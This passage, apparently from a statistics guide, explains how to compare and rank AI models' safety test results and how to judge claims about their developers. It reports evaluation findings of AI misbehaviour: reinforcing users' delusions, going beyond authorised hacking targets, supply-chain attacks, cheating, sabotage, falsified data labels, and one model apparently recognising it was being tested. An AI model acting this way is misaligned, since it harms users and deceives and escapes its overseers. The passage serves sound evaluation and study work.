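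People should label a random sample of transcripts from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts. In a larger test, a random sample contains few failures, so labeling every flagged run and a random sample of the rest can be more efficient. For example, if the judge flagged 114 of A's 1,000 runs, people might confirm 68 as failures and find 1 more among 150 randomly chosen runs that the judge had passed. That one failure represents about 6 among the 886 passed runs, so the estimated failure rate is 74 in 1,000, or 7.4%. This method doesn't assume that the judge is equally accurate on both models, but the estimate is sensitive to the sample of passed runs, where each additional failure would raise it by about 0.6 percentage points.

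The report should give the number of correct flags, false alarms, missed failures and correct passes for each model. A single agreement percentage is misleading when failures are rare, since a judge that passed every run of model A would be right 92.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

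The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, agreement on A's runs is 94.6%. Chance alone would produce 82.8% agreement, so kappa is 0.69. Two people should also independently label some of the same transcripts. If they often disagree about whether model A failed, the definition of failure needs more work before anyone uses it to compare models.

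## Ranking more than two models

Suppose ten models all have a true failure rate of 10%, and a tester gives each of them 40 independent runs. A reader can simulate this by drawing 40 random numbers between 0 and 1 for each model and counting every number below 0.1 as a failure. Over many repeats, the model with the fewest failures has 1.4 on average and the one with the most has 7.1, a gap of about 14 percentage points in failure rate. In a typical repeat, the ten models have 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 failures.

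In this table, the last-place model seems to fail seven times as often as the first-place model. If the tester ran everything again, each would fail about 4 times on average. She might then report that the last-place model had improved and the first-place model had gotten worse, although neither had changed.

A sensible first step is to test whether the ten models differ. The squared distances of the counts from their average of 4 add up to 30. Chance alone gives each count a variance of 40 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.6, and 30/3.6 is 8.3. If the models were equally safe, this ratio would follow a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom and exceed 8.3 about half the time, so the table provides no evidence that they differ.

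### Forty-five comparisons at once

If ten models are equally safe and a tester compares all 45 pairs at the 5% level, she has about a 63% chance of at least one false finding with many runs per model. The chance would be 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵) if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because each model appears in nine pairs. Fisher's test is conservative, and with 40 runs per model and a true failure rate of 10%, it produces at least one "significant" pair in about 32% of repeats.

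The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 pairs needs a p-value of 0.11% or less. The correction works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances. But it makes real differences harder to detect. With 40 runs each, a model with no failures differs significantly from another only if the other fails at least 10 times, compared with 6 in a single test. To detect the difference between failure rates of 7.5% and 22.5% with 80% power, the tester needs about 180 runs per model instead of 85.

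The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios. The difference between Claude and Perplexity passes this stricter threshold if the scenarios count as 18 separate observations, but not if they count as only nine.

The Holm correction gives the same protection against false alarms as the Bonferroni correction and finds at least as many differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six pairs of models, she compares the smallest with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5, then 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can rise because each real difference she finds leaves one fewer pair that could cause a false alarm.

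Suppose she adds two models to her comparison of A and B. Model C fails 14 times in 40 runs and model D fails 22 times. The p-values here come from Fisher's test:

| Pair | Failures | p-value | Holm threshold | Difference established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 3 and 22 | below 0.001% | 0.83% | Yes |
| A and C | 3 and 14 | 0.52% | 1.00% | Yes |
| B and D | 9 and 22 | 0.55% | 1.25% | Yes |
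| A and B | 3 and 9 | 11.5% | 1.67% | No |
| C and D | 14 and 22 | 11.5% | Not reached | No |
| B and C | 9 and 14 | 32% | Not reached | No |

The same three differences would be significant under Bonferroni. If D had failed 21 times, the p-value for B and D would have been 1.05%, which is significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

A tester who only wants to know how one new model compares with nine others needs 9 tests, not 45, and can use a threshold of 0.56%. She has to choose that model before she sees the results.

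### How uncertain a rank is

A rank interval gives the range of ranks that a model could hold. The obvious way to compute one is the bootstrap. The tester resamples her 40 scenarios a few thousand times, keeping all the models' results on each scenario together, and ranks the models again each time. A model's interval is the middle 95% of its ranks.

This method gives wrong answers when models are nearly tied, because it treats the observed rates as if they were the true ones. In the table of ten equal models, the one with 7 failures has about 7 again in a typical resample and comes first, or ties for first, in fewer than 1% of resamples. Its interval therefore excludes first place, even though all ten models are equally safe. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that bootstrap intervals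 can miss the true rank too often whenever there are more than two groups. For a group tied with others, the chance that its interval contains its true rank falls towards zero as the number of groups grows.

Their own method starts from the differences between models:

1. For every pair, compute the difference in failure rates and its standard error.
2. Put an interval of ± c standard errors around each difference, with c large enough that all the intervals are right at once in 95% of repeats. For ten models with equal standard errors, c is about 3.16 instead of the usual 1.96.
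3. For each model, count the models that are clearly safer and those that are clearly less safe, meaning that the interval for the difference excludes zero.

With m models in total, the rank interval is then

from 1 + (number clearly safer) to m − (number clearly less safe)

In large samples, these intervals contain every model's true rank at least 95% of the time, whether the true rates are far apart, close together or identical. If ten models are equally safe, the interval for each will usually, and correctly, run from 1 to 10.

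Forty runs with a handful of failures are not a large sample. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, a paper on free software for these calculations, also describe a version for opinion polls that is valid at any sample size. It replaces the first two steps with exact tests and the Holm correction. The tester can do the same with her Fisher tests:

| Model | Failures in 40 runs | Clearly safer models | Clearly less safe models | Rank interval |
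|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | None | C, D | 1 to 2 |
| B | 9 | None | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | 14 | A | None | 2 to 4 |
| D | 22 | A, B | None | 3 to 4 |

A ranking can also be wrong about the direction of a difference, so Mogstad and colleagues test each pair in both directions, which means 12 one-sided tests for four models. The three differences in the example also pass this stricter check.

The tester can use the same intervals to list the models that might be the safest, here A and B. In one example, Mogstad and colleagues ranked five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do as adults. They found that only one area could be the best, but four could be in the top two.

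Decisions based on a ranking can be unreliable for this reason. In an experiment in and around Seattle, researchers helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods that ranked in the top third for upward mobility. Mogstad and colleagues found that mobility in those neighbourhoods was not statistically higher than in the others, so the families may not have moved anywhere better. International school test rankings were much more reliable. Even allowing for uncertainty, only a few countries could be among the top or bottom three.

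A rank interval covers only the uncertainty included in the standard errors. If the 40 runs come from 10 scenarios, those standard errors have to be clustered by scenario. The interval also omits uncertainty from the judge. Changing the wording of the judge's prompt alone changed the order of models in the middle of Zhang's ranking.

### League tables of schools and surgeons

Statisticians argued about ranking public services thirty years ago. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examined rankings of British schools and American surgeons. Most of those rankings were based on far more observations than a typical safety comparison.

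For the schools, they used the exam results of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier exam results. In a random sample of 75 institutions, they could not tell the two institutions apart in about two thirds of the possible pairs.

New York State published death rates after heart bypass operations for 87 named surgeons. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at the first 17, whose adjusted death rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%. Although each had operated on at least 222 patients, only five could be placed in the upper or lower half with confidence. The surgeon in last place had done the fewest operations, a common pattern because small samples produce more extreme results. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, likewise warn that small institutions may get blame or credit they don't deserve.

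Critics of the New York figures pointed out that 46% of the surgeons had moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year, and blamed this on how the figures were adjusted for patients' risk. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought that so much movement was unavoidable when ranking people who perform about equally well. Their rank intervals came from the kind of simulation that Mogstad and colleagues later criticised, so the ranks may have been even less certain than they reported.

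They recommended using rankings to pick out institutions at the extremes for a closer look, not as final judgments. A tester can use a small comparison the same way. If one model comes last out of ten after 40 runs, that is a good reason to run more conversations with it.

### Pulling extreme scores towards the average

The best and worst scores in a table are usually too extreme, because luck helped to put them there. A multilevel model corrects for this by moving each score towards the average, which is called shrinkage:

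estimate = average + B × (observed rate − average)

B = variance between models / (variance between models + variance from chance)

In the table of ten equal models, the counts have a variance of 30/9, or 3.3. Chance alone would produce a variance of 3.6, so there is no excess variance to attribute to real differences. B is therefore zero, and the estimate for every model is 10%, which is correct.

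Suppose ten other models fail 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 times in 40 runs each. The average failure rate is still 10%, but the variance of the counts is 10.7. If 3.6 of that comes from chance, the other 7.1 comes from real differences, and B is 7.1/10.7, or 0.66. The estimate for the best model rises from 0% to 3.4%, and the estimate for the worst falls from 25% to 19.9%.

Shrinkage can change the order of the models only when they have different numbers of runs. If an eleventh model failed 3 of 10 runs, its observed rate of 30% would be the highest in the table. But chance accounts for more of the variance with so few runs, so B would fall to 0.33 and the model's shrunken estimate would be 16.6%, below the 19.9% for the model that failed 10 of 40 runs.

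These calculations use a simple approximation, but statistical software can fit the full statistical model. With only three or four language models, the variance between them is too uncertain for shrinkage to help much. Shrinkage also assumes that the models are broadly alike, so it makes a model that is much worse than the rest look better than it is. The tester should therefore publish the original counts as well.

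Shrinkage makes the models' estimates more accurate but also moves them closer together, so the ranks don't become more certain. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied shrinkage to the surgeons, the number they could confidently place in one half of the list fell from five to two.

### Forming tiers

Sorting four models into a safer tier and a less safe one is difficult because two models can each be indistinguishable from a third and still be distinguishable from each other. The data separate A from C, but not A from B or B from C. If a tester put A and B in one tier because they are tied, and then added C because it is tied with B, she would hide the difference she had found between A and C.

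One solution is to let tiers overlap:

1. Before the test, choose the pairwise test and the correction for multiple comparisons.
2. Test every pair and sort the models by observed failure rate.
3. Starting from the safest model, form the largest group in which no pair differs significantly. Do the same from the next model down, and drop any group that lies entirely inside an earlier one.
4. Give each group a letter and print every letter that applies to a model.

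The example has three overlapping tiers: A and B, B and C, and C and D. Any two models that don't share a tier differ significantly.

If a report needs tiers that don't overlap, the tester can draw a line only where every model above it differs from every model below it. Each model here is tied with its neighbour, so all four would be in one tier, even though D failed seven times as often as A.

### How one safety leaderboard handles ties

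Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard scores models on 500 prompts that ask for help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Each prompt has its own list of yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains usable information. A model's risk score is the average percentage of questions that a majority of three judges answered "yes", so a lower score is better.

Scale AI explains the rule for ties on another of its leaderboards. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better, meaning that their 95% intervals lie entirely on the better side of its own. The Fortress ranks fit this rule. The page, last updated in September 2025, has a table of 26 models and a longer list of 46:

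| Model | Risk score | Rank among 26 | Rank among 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 ± 2.34 | 1 | 2 |
| o3 | 16.01 ± 2.68 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 ± 2.71 | 2 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 21.49 ± 3.06 | 2 | 8 |

In the table of 26, o3 shares first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but o3's interval also overlaps with those of the two models that share second place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above Claude 4 Sonnet only because its interval ends at 15.30 and Claude 4 Sonnet's begins at 15.35, a gap of 0.05 points.

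In the longer list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 are no longer tied, although their scores are the same, because only one of the added models is significantly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two are significantly better than o3. Under this rule, two models share a rank when the same number of models are significantly better than each of them, so adding other companies' models can create or break a tie.

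The overlap rule is stricter than a direct test, so it also misses some differences that a direct test would find, such as the one between o3 and o4-mini (p-value about 0.8%). This strictness gives some protection against false findings, but not enough for 325 pairs. Even if all 26 models were equally safe, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one pair of intervals did not overlap.

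By autumn 2026, the front page of Scale Labs listed the top three Fortress scores as 5.78 ± 1.26, 8.24 ± 1.93 and 9.48 ± 1.34, and ranked them 1, 2 and 3. The first two intervals overlap, so the rule would have given 1, 1 and 2.

Some organisations give grades instead of ranks. MLCommons, an industry group, grades each system in its AILuminate test from Poor to Excellent by comparing it with a reference model built from two of the safest small open-weight systems. A system is Poor if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, Fair if it gives more than 1.5 times as many, and Good if it is close to the reference.

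With grades, a tester doesn't have to rank similar models, but the boundaries between grades are sharp. Suppose she used these limits in a test of 40 runs, with a reference known to fail 10% of the time. A model exactly as safe as the reference would be graded Fair or worse in 10% of tests, because it would fail more than 6 times. She should therefore report the interval along with the grade.

### Several behaviours in one score

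A ranking needs one number per model, so a report that covers several behaviours has to combine them. The order can depend on how it does so. Suppose the tester also checks whether A and B support a bad decision to please the user, and whether they help with weapons:

| Behaviour (40 runs each) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a delusion | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Supports a bad decision | 40.0% | 20.0% |
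| Helps with a weapon | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Average with delusions counted twice | 14.4% | 16.3% |

A is better with delusions, but B has the better average. If the tester counts delusions twice, perhaps because she is advising a mental health service, A has the better average. The ranking therefore depends on the weights even before chance is considered, and chance adds more uncertainty. The 2.5-point difference between the unweighted averages has a 95% interval from about −6 to 11 points.

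A plain average also treats a percentage point of every behaviour as equally bad. If A's rate of helping with weapons rose from 2.5% to 10%, its average would go up by 2.5 points, the same as if its rate of supporting bad decisions rose from 40% to 47.5%. Dividing total failures by total runs adds another hidden weighting, because the behaviour with the most runs counts most.

Published indexes involve the same kind of choice. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages six tests and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. One test measures how useful a model is for virology questions that could serve harmful purposes, and another measures overconfidence on difficult academic questions. Because the index is an average, a better score on the second test can offset a worse score on the first.

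Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in models after further training on narrow tasks. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The researchers report the eight results separately and use the combined score only to rank the models.

Reporting behaviours separately increases the number of comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so three behaviours make 135 comparisons, and the Holm correction should cover all of them. The tester can still claim an overall order between two models if one is clearly safer on every behaviour. Otherwise she should try several reasonable sets of weights for the behaviours and report whether the order changes.

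## From a model's result to a claim about its developer

When one company's chatbot ranks first, readers tend to conclude that the company takes more care than its competitors and that its next chatbot will be safe too. The unit of observation for such conclusions is the model. Talking to one model teaches a tester little about the company's other models, just as repeating one story teaches her little about other stories.

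Write K for the number of models she tests from one developer, ν² for the variance between the true failure rates of that developer's models, and ε² for the variance that chance adds to one model's measured rate. The variance of the developer's average is then

Var(average) = ν²/K + ε²/K

More runs reduce only ε². After a million conversations with one model, the tester knows that model's failure rate almost exactly, but K is still 1. She can't even estimate ν², because estimating spread takes failure rates from at least two models.

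### Two models from each of two developers

Suppose developer X sells two models that fail in 5% and 15% of runs, and developer Y sells two that fail in 20% and 40%. If each model had 40 runs, X's models failed in 8 of 80 runs (10%) and Y's in 24 of 80 (30%), and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.3%. But this test counts each run as an observation, and for a claim about developers there are only two observations per developer, one for each model.

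A t-test on the four failure rates uses the right number. X's rates lie 5 points either side of their average, which gives a variance of 5² + 5² = 50. Y's lie 10 points either side, which gives 200. The average of the two variances is 125, so

SE = √(125/2 + 125/2) = 11.2 points

t = 20 / 11.2 = 1.8

Each pair of models contributes one degree of freedom, for a total of two. With so few, a t of 1.8 has a p-value of about 22%, and the 95% interval for the difference between the developers extends from −28 to 68 points. This calculation doesn't use the number of runs, so the p-value would still be about 22% if the same four rates came from 40,000 runs each.

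The t-test also assumes that models' failure rates follow a bell curve, and four models are too few to check this. A test that uses only the ranking of the models avoids the assumption but has even less power. There are six ways to assign four models to two developers, with two models each. In two of the six, one developer has both of the safer models, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/6, or 33%. With three models per developer the minimum is 10%, and with four it is 2.9%. To detect a gap like the one between X and Y with 80% power, a t-test needs about six models from each. Many companies don't have six current models, and a company's models often share training data and methods, so they are not fully independent observations.

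### Five models and one invented user

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a CUNY and King's College London study of delusional users, shows how much two models from one company can differ. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues tested five models from four companies. A researcher first played a troubled man called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant, an earlier OpenAI model, which came to reinforce his delusions. The team then gave this transcript to each of the five models as if it were the model's own conversation, and added a new message from Lee.

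The researchers sent each model 12 such messages with no earlier conversation, again after 50 turns and again after all 116. They sent four more messages only after the full transcript, so each model gave 40 replies, one for each combination of message and conversation length. Raters who did not know which model wrote a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on each of four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to outside help.

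| Model | Company | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Nicholls and colleagues were careful to count the 12 messages, rather than the individual replies, as observations, and they corrected for multiple comparisons. Each of the three riskier models differed significantly from both safer models, and no two models within a group differed significantly from each other. The two tiers are therefore sound for these five models with this one user. All 12 messages come from Lee, so the tests can't show how the models would treat someone with a different delusion.

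The table is much weaker evidence about companies. The gap in risk between OpenAI's two models is 1.39 points, more than three quarters of the gap between the best and worst models in the study. An analysis of variance divides the variation between companies by the variation within them, and a ratio well above 1 would be evidence that companies differ. The ratio here is 0.6, but it is very uncertain because only OpenAI had two models in the study, and Nicholls and colleagues had picked GPT-4o as a high-risk baseline after reports linking it to users' delusions.

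Luke Nicholls, the lead author, drew two conclusions about the companies in an interview with 404 Media. The first was that it is reasonable to expect better safety from them, because recent progress shows that it is technically feasible. The study supports this well, since one or two models that resist delusions are enough to prove that they are possible. The second was that some companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, had put real effort into the problem, while others were not making time for enough testing and research. He limited the claim about effort to the models he had tested, and with one model each from Anthropic, Google and xAI, the scores give little support for extending it beyond them.

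Company documents and employees' accounts are more direct evidence of a developer's choices than its models' test results. Nicholls and colleagues point out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 tracks how often the model encourages delusions, while Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro concentrates on catastrophic risks. They also cite press reports in which former xAI employees say the company neglected safety. This evidence has its own weaknesses, but its value doesn't depend on how many models someone has tested.

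### More users, or more models

*SimAI* (2026) applied the same scoring to conversations with 42 simulated users. Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest risk and GPT-4o the highest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. This makes the result for those three models more convincing, because it no longer depends on one invented user. It provides no further evidence about their developers, because the comparison still includes only one model from each company.

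Adding models does little to make a comparison between two developers more precise unless some come from the developer with fewer. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a fixed script of 30 messages sent to fifteen models: eight from Anthropic, three each from OpenAI and Google, and one from DeepSeek. If models vary equally within each company, the standard error of the difference between Anthropic and DeepSeek is proportional to √(1/8 + 1/1), or about 1.06. With two models from each, it would be proportional to √(1/2 + 1/2), or 1. Comparing eight models with one is therefore slightly less precise than comparing two with two, although the eight give a better idea of how much models vary.

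DelusionEval, the test built from real users' chat logs, comes closer to a comparison of companies. Moore and colleagues found that three Claude models endorsed a delusion in 11.9%, 12.3% and 15.2% of replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 32.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.8%. The two companies' averages differ by 33 percentage points, but the two Gemini models are so far apart that a t-test on the five models still gives a p-value of about 5%. We can reasonably suspect a difference between the companies, but the calculation leaves out Google's smaller models and covers one behaviour out of many.

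Comparing a different pair of models can even reverse the ranking of two companies. In AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat in 7.8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In AISI's July runs with live internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of scope more often than Sol. Both the test and the Anthropic model differed, so either could explain the reversal.

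### When the models on sale are all that matters

A buyer might object that she doesn't care about models a company could have built, because she can choose only among the models on sale, and those are not a sample from a larger population.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If a claim covers N models and the tester has measured K of them, the variance between models is multiplied by a finite population correction:

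Var(average) = (1 − K/N) × ν²/K + ε²/K

If X and Y each sell only two models and the tester has measured all four, K equals N and the first term disappears. The only remaining uncertainty is from the runs, so the p-value of 0.3% is the right one if the runs are independent. The objection is correct for a claim such as "the models that X sells today fail less often, on average, than the models that Y sells today".

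But a buyer rarely needs this average, because she will use only one model. If she has to choose between X's worse model (6 failures in 40) and Y's better one (8 in 40), the choice is less clear than the company averages make it look, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 77% for the difference.

The objection also fails when the claim covers more than today's models. Someone signing a three-year contract will receive models that don't exist yet. Based on the four rates above, the 95% range for X's next model is 0% to about 69%. A regulator who wants to know whether X has better safety practices has the same problem, because those practices affect every model X develops. In both cases, the models on sale are a small, non-random sample of the models the claim covers.

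### The tested system and the product people use

Even a claim about one model can be wrong if the tester measured a different version from the one the public uses. The Princeton audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT product with the same models accessed through the API. A third model, Kimi K2, played a user in 14 situations, such as a manic episode or a conspiracy theory. For each situation, it held one 20-turn conversation with each of the four combinations of model and access method, making 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants scored every reply.

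The API version of GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, as the version in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the ChatGPT version showed more negative behaviour than the API version, but the difference was smaller.

The differences go in opposite directions, so a tester can't apply one correction to all her API results. GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and roughly six or more times as much through the API. The API results therefore overstate GPT-5's advantage in ChatGPT. If two models were closer together, the choice of interface could change which one ranked higher.

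OpenAI's documentation describes the two API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models, so the audit assumed that the underlying models were identical. It could not determine whether hidden instructions, filters or something else caused the gap. It also had only 14 conversations per combination, and the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). Differences of twofold or fortyfold are hard to explain as scoring noise, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

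The Princeton team also found that the API version of GPT-5 had changed. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark had recorded about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. In October, with the same 14 opening prompts, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a general change in the test is unlikely to explain the reversal. Anyone who had tested one company's model in August and another's in October could have mistaken this change for a difference between companies.

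Daily testing can reveal such changes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions were about facts and civic matters, not dangerous requests. Some chatbots failed to notice that a policy or figure had changed, and one abandoned an answer that had been coherent. But one answer a day can't separate an update from random variation. Chance is the more likely explanation if a chatbot is wrong on Sunday, right on Monday and wrong again on Tuesday, while an update is more likely if every answer changes on one date and stays changed. Asking each question several times a day would make the two easier to tell apart.

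Companies often respond to bad results by pointing to a newer or better protected version. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as Help Net Security notes in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. That reply is relevant to what a customer can do with the model, but it doesn't undermine AISI's finding about what the model can do when its safeguards are off or bypassed. Finding out whether the released version is safer requires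 repeating the test on it.

Safeguards can also change a comparison between companies. Suppose one company's model fails in 20% of runs, but its filter stops 90% of those failures. Another company's model fails in 10%, and its filter stops half of them. The second model fails half as often before filtering, but the failure rates after filtering are 2% and 5%, so users of the first company's product are better protected.

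OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* provides real figures, from an internal benchmark of safety when models operate a computer:

| Model | Failure rate without extra safeguard | With OpenAI's AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not tested |

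AutoReview, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions, reduces the ratio between Sol's and Astra's rates from nine to about two and a half. Comparing Sol's 4.3% with the Claude models' rates would be unfair, because Anthropic's products may have protections that OpenAI did not include. The first column also shows why the comparison has to be between models rather than companies. Astra has the lowest rate, but OpenAI's two models average 12.2% and Anthropic's three average 13.1%, so the table contains practically no evidence that the companies differ.

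### Two successive OpenAI models

A company's newer model can be safer than its predecessor on one test and less safe on another. After OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking task would go beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. According to Help Net Security, Sol was the safer of the two in AISI's simulated attacks.

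OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs, but if 48.2% is a simple share of them, there were at least 56, the smallest number that produces that percentage (27 of 56). If Astra also had 56 runs, its result of no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. The difference between the models on this test would still be far too large to be due to chance.

The system card, the technical document that OpenAI published with Astra, contains more counts. Sarah Gooding summarizes them in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.) The counts include an earlier set of AISI results and a test by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models.

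| Test | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | Goes beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| AISI, published in September 2026 | Completes a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI in the system card, internet use not addressed | Attacks projects outside its task | Not given | 12.0% (60 of 499) |
| AISI in the system card, internet use prohibited | Attacks projects outside its task | Not given | 0.4% (2 of 500) |
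| Apollo Research | Falsifies data labels | 36% (36 of 100) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Receives a flag for serious misbehaviour | 73 flags | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks |

The instructions explain a large part of the variation. When AISI prohibited internet access instead of leaving it unspecified, Astra's rate fell by a factor of 30. OpenAI's test had an authorised target, so its instructions may have been closer to AISI's stricter version, under which Astra also rarely failed. Astra's 0% and 29.2% can therefore both be accurate. OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards and AISI disabled Astra's cyber classifiers, so switched-off safeguards don't explain the gap.

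AISI's two main figures for Astra, 12.0% and 29.2%, can't describe the same failures in the same runs, since 29.2% of 499 runs would be about 146 failures, not 60. Gooding mentions that AISI also looked at a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to scope violations. If the September figure came from a similar selection, we would expect a higher rate, but the published accounts don't show whether it did, and they don't give its run counts. The smallest count that fits the September percentages for both models is 48 runs per model, though larger counts also fit. With 48 runs each, Astra would have 14 failures and Sol 3, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.6%.

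AISI's September figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Astra is the better hacker. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, it succeeded in 42.4% of cases and Sol in 30.3%. Sol may therefore have started attacks that it couldn't complete. But skill probably doesn't account for the whole difference in completed attacks, because AISI also found that Astra carried out various unsanctioned activities more often than Sol.

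On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's statement that Astra is its most aligned model. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's scope test, in the coding simulation and on Apollo's labelling task, but worse in AISI's simulated attacks. Apollo gave the low rates it measured little weight, partly because Astra often indicated that it recognised the tests. Comparing two successive models also captures only one change, so even if every test had favoured Astra, the results couldn't show whether OpenAI's models are steadily becoming safer.

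Gooding notes that OpenAI's launch announcement reported the fall from 48% to 0% but left out AISI's findings, which were in the accompanying system card. The announcement therefore gave readers the most flattering comparison without mentioning the attacks.

### When developers test each other's models

Any company that tests its own models against a competitor's has an interest in the result. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to reduce this conflict of interest by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, covers four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

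OpenAI's models again differed greatly from one another. Bowman and colleagues judged that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. But o4-mini did worse than Anthropic's models on many measures in the report's largest automated test.

That test averaged each model's scores over roughly 1,250 conversations, so chance was a minor problem. The design was a bigger one, and Bowman and colleagues list several ways in which it could have favoured one side:

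- They had built and tuned the test software for Claude. It handled tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's own interface, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of transcripts.
- A version of Claude conducted the conversations, and another Claude model scored them. The judge did not see the models' names, except when a model identified itself.
- They knew their own models better and had more access to them. They also had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro, which did not work with their software.
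- They had designed one set of scenarios around known weaknesses of Claude, which could make OpenAI's models look better.

These biases don't all have the same direction, and one of them can make a model look either worse or better. A model that struggles with tools may look confused in one test, but harmless in another because it can't complete the harmful action. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to capability under their own imperfect tool setup, rather than to a greater tendency to cause harm.

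Both companies also relaxed some external safety filters and used the API, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude app. Bowman and colleagues say they aimed for broad impressions and did not prioritize precise comparisons between the companies' models. They recommend reading the results on harmful actions by agents only as proof that the models are capable of such behaviour.

Test results are most believable when they go against the tester's interest. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that o3 matched or beat its own models, so that finding deserves more weight than its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The criticism may well be correct, but a test with a hidden bias towards Claude could also have produced it. The two companies exchanged results before publication, which helps to catch misunderstandings but can't correct a bias in the scenarios or the software. To correct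 that, an outside group would have to choose the models and run both companies' tests on all of them.

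## Reporting a small comparison and checking a published one

A reader can check a comparison only if the report contains the necessary numbers. Some reports don't even give the number of runs, as OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't for its scope test. A tester is less likely to leave something out if she drafts the report before the first run.

### Current practice and official guidance

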